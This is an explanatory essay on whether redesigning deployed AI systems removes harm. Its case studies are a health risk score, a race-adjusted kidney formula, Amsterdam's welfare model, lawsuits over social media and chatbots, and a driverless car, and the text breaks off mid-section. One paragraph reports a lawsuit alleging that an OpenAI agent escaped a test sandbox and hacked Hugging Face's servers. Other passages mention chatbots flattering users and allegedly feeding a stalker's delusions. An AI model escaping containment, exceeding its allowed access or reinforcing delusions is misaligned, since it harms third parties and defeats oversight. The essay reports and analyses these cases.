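# Can redesigning deployed AI systems remove the harm they do?

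## The claim that AI harms are design faults

Redesigning an AI system means changing it after it has gone into use, usually because it has done harm. The makers of systems as different as a hospital's risk score, a city's fraud model, a driverless car, a social media feed and a chatbot have much the same options. They can change the data the system learned from, the quantity it predicts (its target), the goal its training pushes towards (its objective), the safeguards around it, or the interface people use. Companies and regulators often try such changes first because they see a harmful system as a badly designed one that better engineering will fix.

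A design fault, on this view, is a harmful feature that the makers chose and could have chosen otherwise. A kitchen knife's sharpness is not a fault, even though it cuts fingers, because a knife too blunt to cut a finger would not cut a carrot either. A handle that slips when wet is a fault, because a different handle would have cost little and left the knife just as useful. Whether a given harm from AI could have been avoided in the same way, without making the system less useful, is a question of fact.

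### How a trained model gets its behaviour

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, while in machine learning the programmer sets up a procedure that finds them. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple risk score may have a few dozen parameters, and a chatbot has many billions. Training starts from a record of past cases. For each case, the procedure feeds the known facts into the formula, compares the output with the recorded answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the output closer to that answer. After many passes the formula fits the record well, and its makers use it on new cases whose answers aren't yet known.

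The answer recorded for each case is called the target, or label. For a model f with parameters θ, and cases with facts x and targets y, training looks for the θ that minimizes the average of L(f_θ(x), y) over all the cases, where L measures the size of the error. This average, called the training objective, reflects the makers' purpose for the model only so far as y happens to match that purpose.

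Often the target a model is trained to predict is a poor match for what its makers want to know, because that is hard to measure and they settle for a proxy, something easier to measure. Suppose a school district wants to find children who need help with reading, and trains a model on records of which children had a tutor. On the north side of town, 60% of struggling readers had one, because their parents asked, compared with 30% of equally weak readers on the south side. A model that uses each child's address and fits these records perfectly will score a struggling reader at 0.6 in the north and 0.3 in the south. If the district offers help to everyone above 0.5, the south side gets none. More data of the same kind or a better formula would not fix this, because the model already predicts correctly how likely each child is to have had a tutor. The district has to change the target, for instance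 to the result of a reading test.

Developers train chatbots by the same procedure, but with different targets. They first train a chatbot to predict the next word or part of a word in a vast body of text. They then train it further on a reward signal, a score that rises when a reply is the kind they want. The score may come from human raters, users' ratings, or a second model that imitates the raters. This score is also a proxy, because a rater can tell more easily whether an answer is pleasing than whether it is true.

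In a social media feed, part of the objective is set outside training. Several models each predict one action, such as a click or a reply, and a formula ranks the posts by multiplying each prediction by a weight and adding up the results. The company's staff set the weights and can change them without retraining the models. Companies usually design these formulas to increase engagement, which is use measured in clicks, replies and time spent.

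A deployed AI system includes safeguards and an interface as well as a model. The safeguards might include a filter that blocks certain requests, a limit on the roads a car may use, or a rule that an official must review every flagged case. The interface determines what people see and what they can do about it. Changing the safeguards or the interface is quick because it leaves the model as it was, but anyone who gets past the safeguards can still get the unwanted behaviour. Changing the model itself means retraining it with new data, a new target or a new reward signal, which can unintentionally change other behaviour too.

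### The argument and its advocates

Set out in steps, the case for redesign has three premises:

1. The harmful behaviour follows from choices that the system's makers made.
2. The makers can change those choices centrally and cheaply, since one update reaches every copy.
3. Once they have changed them, the harm stops.

People built and released these systems, so it is hard to deny that their choices lie behind the behaviour, though "choice" has to be understood broadly. Staff at a chatbot company choose the training text, the raters, the reward and the release date. These choices can lead the chatbot to flatter a troubled user, although nobody wrote the flattering sentence and staff may not have foreseen how their choices would produce it.

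The premise that updates are cheap and central fits software that a company runs on its own servers fairly well. It fits poorly when the company has published a model's parameters, because people who run their own copies don't have to install updates. The premise also leaves out costs beyond engineering. A change that takes one programmer a week can cost a company far more if people then use the product less.

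The argument's practical promise depends on its third premise, that the harm then stops, and reasoning alone cannot establish it. Testing it requires a system that someone has changed and some measure of what happened afterward. Seven cases allow such a test: a health risk score, a welfare screening model, driving software, police facial recognition, social media feeds, ChatGPT, and the image generator of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

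The economist Sendhil Mullainathan made this argument in a newspaper column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), which compared two studies of racial discrimination that he had helped to write. In the first, from 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, a random half of which had distinctively black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more calls for interviews. The other study found that a score used by American health systems to choose patients for extra care understated the needs of black patients.

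Mullainathan compared how hard it was to detect the bias in each study and how hard it was to fix. The résumé study took months of faxing applications and waiting by specially opened phone lines, and it found bias on average without showing that any particular firm was at fault. The health study was a statistical exercise that, in effect, ran hundreds of thousands of patients through the program and recorded what it would do with each. The two differed even more in repair, because training people out of implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best, he wrote, whereas he and his colleagues had already built a prototype of a corrected score, and so had the manufacturer.

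The column is more guarded than its title. Mullainathan thought the benefits depended on regulation that the United States did not have. Companies would need to store the data they used to build and test their algorithms, and a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine it. Even then, he expected the country's structural bias to persist, and he thought a society's biases were no easier to fix than a person's. His claim is therefore only that a program is easier to correct than a hiring manager, which leaves open what happens when hiring managers, doctors or police officers go on using the corrected program.

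*Biased Algorithms* rests on a longer argument about who is responsible for what an algorithm does, which Mullainathan made with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economist Jens Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). They observed that people choose the outcome to predict, the facts the model may use and the sample it trains on, and that the results are extremely sensitive to these choices. Because a builder has to make each choice explicitly, an investigator can examine it for discrimination, which nobody can do with the thoughts in an employer's mind. For the same reason, they thought algorithms could promote equity, given the right safeguards. They also warned against confusing "algorithmic" with "objective", because a model trained on past arrests will carry over any discrimination that went into them. In practice, explicit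 choices help an investigator only if the company has kept a record of them and hands it over.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the fault lies deeper, in his field's idea of success. Engineers build machines to pursue objectives that the engineers supply. If they leave out something that people care about, the machine will sacrifice it for small gains in what they included, and a more capable machine will do so more thoroughly. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. His present-day example was feeds that maximise clicks. A feed can get more clicks by showing people what they like, but also by changing their tastes until they become easier to predict.

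Mullainathan would replace a bad target with a better one. Russell doubts that anyone can write down a complete objective for a powerful system, so he proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and infer it from how people behave. That uncertainty would give them a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch them off. Both men, though, trace the harm to how engineers specify what a machine should do, which engineers can change.

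Regulators call a version of this argument "safety by design". Australia's eSafety Commissioner has promoted it under that name since 2018, asking companies to anticipate harm and build in protection before release. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to be safe by design. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then control the remaining risks and inform the people who use the system. Safety engineers have long worked in that order, preferring a guard on a saw to a warning sign, for example. Regulators who take this approach would rather companies make a system safe before release than redesign it afterwards.

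### Design defects in law

American product liability law gives juries a way to decide whether a harm resulted from a design fault. Many state courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a digest of the law by the American Law Institute. Under it, a product is defective in design if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and if leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe. A plaintiff has to identify a particular change that the maker could have adopted, and the court weighs the change's cost and its effect on the product's usefulness.

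States differ on what a plaintiff must prove. In California a plaintiff can win by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In 2015 Florida's Supreme Court declined to make plaintiffs produce an alternative design.

Lawyers usually plead a design defect as two claims, one in strict liability, which concerns the state of the product, and one in negligence, which concerns the care its maker took. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes both claims and also alleges failure to warn on the same two grounds.

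In software cases, a court also has to accept that an app is a product and separate the app's design from the words and pictures that pass through it, which free speech law may protect. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test for chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than ideas expressed in it, and she declined at that stage to call the chatbot's output protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a different design would have saved Setzer.

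A social media case did reach a jury in Los Angeles, where a 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified only as Kaley G.M., sued over her use of Instagram and YouTube as a child. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers therefore attacked features such as autoplay rather than the posts, and argued that these features led to longer and less intentional use, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had dismissed the strict liability claims against the platforms in 2023 but allowed the negligence claims to proceed, so the jurors had to decide whether the companies had taken reasonable care, not whether Instagram counts as a product.

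On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found against both companies. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, and found that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm. The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn users. Meta's share of the $6 million in damages was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*.

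In June, Kuhl refused to grant a new trial. Insurance Journal (2026) quoted her view that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", and that Section 230 does not address a company's design choices. Meta and Google have appealed, and Meta calls the plaintiff's theory an improper way to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. The objection has some force, because autoplay holds viewers' attention only if they want to watch the next video.

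The verdict is good evidence that a jury will attribute harm to features a company chose, but weaker evidence that removing those features removes the harm. A feature can be a substantial factor in the harm without being the only cause, and a finding about one young woman's past does not measure what happens to millions of users when a company switches a feature off. Meta addressed causation in its public reply, quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), saying that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

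An award of damages does not require a company to redesign its product, though the prospect of thousands of similar lawsuits may persuade it to. A settlement can include such a requirement. In August 2026, about a week after opening arguments in a separate trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 47 states, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Ruwitch (2026) called the changes sweeping in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. Companies have also chosen to settle before a jury could hear the argument again. Snap did so in November, after Alphabet, Meta and TikTok, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026).

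Plaintiffs have brought the same theory against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Florida's suit of June 2026 has ten counts, including strict liability for design defect, deceptive acts and breaches of children's privacy law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes the redesign sought in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions. The plaintiff wants a court to make OpenAI stop providing therapy through ChatGPT, bar it from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people, and add safeguards against reinforcing delusional beliefs. The first two demands would remove functions that other users may value, and the alternative-design test makes a court weigh that kind of loss.

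California's suit of 16 November 2026 seeks a similar remedy by another route. It arose from an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own through software, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges public nuisance and deception. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

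These are allegations, and the case is pending. The case also stretches the idea of a design fault, because the agent was being tested when it did the damage, and Bonta is targeting how OpenAI builds and tests models at least as much as any product it sells. OpenAI replied that it has strengthened its safeguards since July, and that the state has singled it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the challenge is that widespread, its cause may lie partly outside any one company's designs, though that would not excuse OpenAI.

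### Accident, misuse and structure

People who study the risks of AI commonly sort them into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that both labels describe only the last step in a chain of causes. They added a third category, structure, which covers the incentives and competitive pressures that surround a technology and that the technology reshapes.

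A more careful engineer would make an accident much less likely, and a user with different motives or less access would be much less likely to misuse a system. But when the cause of harm is structural, the risk stays about the same no matter which single party behaves better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

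Their main example is a driverless Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. An oversensitive brake would have made the car look bad beside its competitors, and the engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

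By the definition above, the disabled brake was a design fault: somebody chose to disable it, that choice contributed to a death, and a different setting was available. Leaving the brake on would probably have saved the pedestrian, whatever the company's incentives, so redesign can help even when a harm has a structural cause. But engineers under the same pressure will soon face another trade-off between safety and appearances, and repairing the brake won't change how they decide. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that technical improvements are not enough, and that somebody, usually a legislature, an agency or a court, also has to change the pressures.

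Redesign is best suited to accidents, because the makers want the same outcome as everyone else and only need to find the error. Misuse covers any harm that a user causes by using a system against its rules or intended purpose. Makers can respond by restricting what the system will do, but determined users will look for ways around the restrictions, and the restrictions may also block people with legitimate reasons.

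Real cases do not fit neatly into the categories of accident and misuse. Michigan Public reported that, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. That is a finding about how a company handled other people's misuse. A feed that keeps a teenager awake until three in the morning may be working as designed, for a user who has broken no rule. Neither accident nor misuse describes that harm well, and if the company earns its money from the time users spend on the feed, that incentive is part of the explanation.

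### Three tests of success

People who disagree about whether a redesign worked are often using different tests. The narrowest test is whether the system behaves better, for example whether equally weak readers now get equal scores, or whether a chatbot refuses a request it used to grant. A company can check this before release on a fixed set of cases, so this evidence is the first available and the least expensive to collect.

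A harder test is whether the harm that prompted the change has fallen, for example whether fewer people crash, lose a benefit or go to jail for someone else's crime. This requires counting such events among real people before and after the change, and allowing for whatever else changed in the meantime. The count can stay flat even if the system has improved, because officials may ignore its better scores or because the system's original behaviour caused less of the harm than people assumed.

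The most demanding test of a redesign is whether total harm in the world falls. Changing one system can move a harm to another group, product or provider, an effect called displacement. For example, if one image generator refuses a request, the user may open another. Exposure, meaning the number of people or occasions on which the system could do harm, can also grow. The expected number of harms from a system is the number of occasions for harm multiplied by the share that result in harm, and the total is the sum across every system people might use. If a chatbot harms a user in one conversation out of 10,000, then 10 million conversations produce 1,000 harms. If its maker halves the rate but use triples, 30 million conversations produce 1,500 harms. The company can truthfully report that its product is twice as safe, even though the number of harms has risen by 50%. The redesign has not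 removed the harm, although the extra 20 million conversations may have done a great deal of good and the growth may have had nothing to do with the repair.

Less evidence is available for each successive test. Developers have the data to judge their own system's behaviour, but counts of harm are usually in hospital records, police files and crash reports held by others. Measuring total harm would also require figures from competing products and an estimate of what would have happened without the redesign.

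## A health risk score corrected by changing what it predicts

The health score in Mullainathan's column is the strongest evidence for redesign, because researchers traced its harm to a single choice and then tried a different one. American hospitals and insurers use such scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so health systems try to reserve them for the patients who need the most care, assuming those patients will benefit most. By industry estimates, such scores are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

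Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial product using the scores, the data that went into them, the target, and the patients' later medical records, all provided by a large academic hospital. Outside researchers rarely get this much access. The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as black and 43,539 who identified as white, observed between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program. For anyone above the 55th percentile, it sent information to the patient's own doctor, who was asked to consider enrollment.

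### Equal costs and unequal illness

A score R is well calibrated for a quantity Y if people with the same score have the same average Y, whichever group they belong to. For black and white patients, that means E[Y | R, black] = E[Y | R, white], where E is the average. Obermeyer and his colleagues checked this for two quantities.

Black and white patients with the same risk score had similar care costs in the following year, but the black patients were sicker. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anemia than white patients with the same score.

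The model did not use race. It predicted total medical spending in the coming year, and among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients. They had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggested other barriers, such as distance, transport, and the demands of work and child care, along with distrust of the health system and doctors' biases, but did not measure how much each contributed. Whatever the causes, even a model that predicted spending perfectly would have understated how ill black patients were.

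Cost was an understandable thing to predict, because insurance claims record spending precisely, sick people do tend to cost more, and one purpose of the program was to save money. Nonprofit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar models, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used ones by how accurately they predicted cost. Obermeyer (2024) told the Senate Finance Committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that no health dataset contains a variable for future need.

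### How a new target changes who gets help

Suppose a program has two places and three candidates. Ruth and Dolores are equally ill, with four chronic conditions each. Ruth lives near the hospital and sees several specialists, and her care will cost $12,000 next year. Dolores works shifts, lives an hour away and often misses appointments, so her care will cost $7,000. Walter has only two conditions but sees doctors often, and his care will cost $9,000.

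A perfectly accurate model will select Ruth and Walter if it predicts cost, but Ruth and Dolores if it predicts the number of conditions.

A target can also combine cost and number of conditions. If each is expressed as a fraction of the highest in the group and the two are weighted equally, Ruth scores 1.00, Dolores 0.79 and Walter 0.63. With only two places available, Dolores keeps hers and Walter is turned away. If the makers put more than three-quarters of the weight on cost, Walter overtakes her again. Somebody has to choose that weight, and the data cannot be used to determine how much savings should matter in a health system.

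### What the retrained models achieved

The paper's best-known figure comes from a simulation. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. The researchers replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker black patients just below it until black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill, which raised the black share to 46.5%. The swaps relied on patients' recorded health in the year the score was supposed to predict, so the result did not come from a working model.

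To see what a real model could do, the researchers trained three new ones on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
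|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of black patients among those the score selected for the program. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, which is a loss for an insurer that runs the program to save money.

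Doctors' judgment, the existing safeguard, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% that random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced. Selecting the patients with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have produced 26.9%.

After this analysis, the researchers contacted the score's manufacturer, Optum, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, black patients in that national dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then changed only the prediction target, to an index that combined health with cost, and kept the same sample, input data and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

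This is strong evidence about the cause, since nothing else in the model changed. But a count of conditions is still a proxy for health. A condition usually enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people who have trouble getting care are more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses. The count may therefore have understated the original gap, and a model trained on it may still underrate some of the patients the cost model missed.

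### What changed in use

The 84% reduction was in a retrained model tested on past records. In 2019 the researchers described deploying an improved predictor as a goal for a later round of development. Optum thanked them but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or else stop using it, according to a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also demanded answers from UnitedHealth and four other large health companies, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office.

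More than four years after the study, Obermeyer did not know whether the correction had reached patients. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024, printed as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Wyden asked him how the companies had responded. Obermeyer said he had worked unpaid with Optum's technical staff to rebuild the algorithm, and that the new version was much less biased. But he said it was "not totally clear" whether Optum was selling that version or the original. He also said that none of the companies that made such scores had publicly disavowed predicting cost, and that he had seen no evidence that they had withdrawn their products.

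Optum may have changed its score without announcing it. Even so, a hospital that buys a "risk" score may not be able to tell what the score predicts. Obermeyer proposed in his written testimony that developers who predict cost should have to say so, and that outsiders should test their products on independent data.

The effect on patients' health is just as uncertain. The 2019 paper did not follow people chosen under the new target to see whether they stayed out of the hospital or lived longer, and Obermeyer's testimony reported no such result. Better selection improves health only if the program helps the people it enrolls. The study also had not led to a general correction of medical data by 2025. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, found that researchers had mostly adjusted models and cutoffs and had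 made few substantive efforts to correct the health data the models learn from.

### The kidney formula

Another medical correction, to a much simpler formula, did reach patients, and researchers counted the results. The formula produces the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how quickly the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Before 2021 they typically reported one figure for black patients and another for everyone else. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), the two common equations multiplied a black patient's result by 1.159 or 1.210. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) explains that the adjustment dated from 1999 and rested on a false theory about creatinine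 and on studies with few black participants.

A higher eGFR means healthier kidneys. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20, and waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor. A black patient whose unadjusted eGFR is 18 does not qualify, because the adjustment multiplies it by 1.159, raising it to 20.9. Her waiting time cannot start until her unadjusted eGFR falls to about 17.3, which takes years for some patients.

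The repair here was to remove race from the inputs. The same change would have done nothing to Optum's model, which had never used race.

A task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a race-free equation in 2021. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant lists, banned race-based formulas in July 2022. But according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, the ban applied to new registrations and not to people already on the list. Those people had already lost waiting time under the old formula, and a new formula could not restore it.

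The network's board therefore approved a further rule in December 2022, which took effect on 5 January 2023 (UNOS, *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*). According to *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), transplant programs had a year to search every black candidate's records for an old test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or lower without it. If they found one, the candidate's waiting time was backdated to the date of that test.

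By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The physician Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues reported these figures in a study of 181,314 candidates, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026 and summarized by HCPLive. The study used an interrupted time series, fitting one trend to the months before the policy and another to the months after, then measuring the jump between them. The transplant rate for black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate for other candidates did not change significantly.

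The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that 7,484 of the credited candidates received a kidney during the study. Some would have received one in that period anyway, so this is not a count of extra transplants. The policy was not randomly assigned, so something else could have raised the rate in January 2023, but it would have had to affect almost only black candidates. Lyden and colleagues found the same pattern in the national transplant registry after adjusting for patient differences such as age, diagnosis and time on dialysis. They found no apparent difference between black and other candidates in deaths on the waiting list after the policy began. Most of the credited candidates were still waiting at that point, so it was too early to judge whether the policy saved lives.

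Kidneys are scarce, and moving one person up a list moves others down. Other candidates outnumber black candidates by more than two to one. If every extra transplant for black candidates would otherwise have gone to someone in the larger group, that group's transplant rate would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000. The study's confidence interval for the group runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so it seems unlikely that other candidates lost that many transplants, though they may have lost some.

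After the jump, black candidates' transplant rate fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, attributed this to the policy being a one-time correction of a past wrong and to the continuing difficulty of getting onto the list. He is probably right about the list, but other candidates' rate fell at the same pace, so the decline may have had little to do with the policy.

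Some patients were also more likely than others to receive the credits. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) describes research by Jesse Schold, which found that 32% of black candidates' listings received a credit in roughly the first year and that the share varied between transplant centers. Some candidates without a credit had never lost any waiting time. But *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that, of 274 eligible patients at one hospital, 109 received credit and 104 lacked the required laboratory records. Khazanchi suggested that some patients learn of their disease only when their kidneys fail, and that some centers have more staff to search for old results. Schold noted that people with better access to care probably have more old tests to find. Unequal access to care, which had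 distorted Optum's cost target, therefore also limited who could benefit from the kidney credits.

### Why these faults were easier to repair

In both cases, researchers could identify the cause, a prediction target in one and a multiplier in the other, and change it without altering the rest of the system. Nobody had an obvious reason to undermine the fix. Patients gain nothing by hiding an illness from a program that offers them nurses, and a blood test from years ago is hard to fake. The health score is a little easier to manipulate, because a hospital could raise its patients' scores by recording more diagnoses, and might do so if money depended on it.

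There was more agreement about how to measure the harm in the kidney case. The threshold of 20 was already in the rules, and OPTN (2024) lists the outcomes its committee planned to monitor, including transplants, deaths on the waiting list and the number of black candidates listed before dialysis. For the health score, the researchers counted chronic conditions, but they acknowledged that health has no single precise measure and several targets were defensible. A program that exists partly to save money could reasonably choose to predict avoidable cost, but this would select fewer black patients than predicting illness.

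The biggest difference was who controlled the repair. OPTN could order every transplant program in the country to search its records, and it could see the results in its registry. Optum was willing to work on a better score, but the company decided whether to sell it and held the information about which version its customers were using.

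## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: bias that moved after correction

Amsterdam's own staff built a model to screen welfare applications, chose how to measure its fairness, corrected it, and tested the corrected version on real applicants before deciding whether to keep it. They began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. That year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to select parents for fraud checks on child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

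Amsterdam gave Smart Check's code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, but privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures below deserve little weight.

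### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and decides whether to pass it to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and, in some cases, visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

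Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first decision, but it could not reject anyone. Under the procedure described in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked each flag, a second investigated, and a third, from another department, decided on the application.

The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped to keep people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing this debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

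The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of formula that people can inspect piece by piece. In its basic form it learns a separate curve for each fact about the applicant, reads a number off each curve and adds the numbers up:

log(s / (1 − s)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here s is the risk score, between 0 and 1, b is a constant, and each f is the curve for one of 15 features. These features included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. An official could see from each curve how much that feature raised or lowered a score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with postal codes and other features that might stand in for ethnicity. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

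City staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether staff would judge a case "investigation-worthy". This judgment was a proxy for a real error in the application, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the health score, and the city acknowledged that it was open to interpretation. Staff had labeled more than half of the training cases investigation-worthy, while in ordinary practice caseworkers flagged about 7% of people on welfare.

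### Four measures of bias

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were justified. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

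The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organizations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

"More likely to be wrongly flagged" can mean several things, and the first model looked different under each. Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures, using counts of four groups. True positives (TP) are applicants the model flagged whose cases needed investigation, and false positives (FP) are those it flagged without cause. True negatives (TN) are applicants it correctly did not flag, and false negatives (FN) are those it should have flagged but didn't.

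| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

A model satisfies statistical parity if it flags the same share of each group. The false positive share is the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. The false discovery rate is the proportion of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. The false positive rate is the proportion of people whose applications were in order whom the model flagged anyway.

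Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. An official who saw only that rate might conclude that the model was too lenient with non-Dutch applicants.

Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share across groups so that the harm of wrongful investigations would fall evenly on them. City officials thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

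### Why the measures conflict

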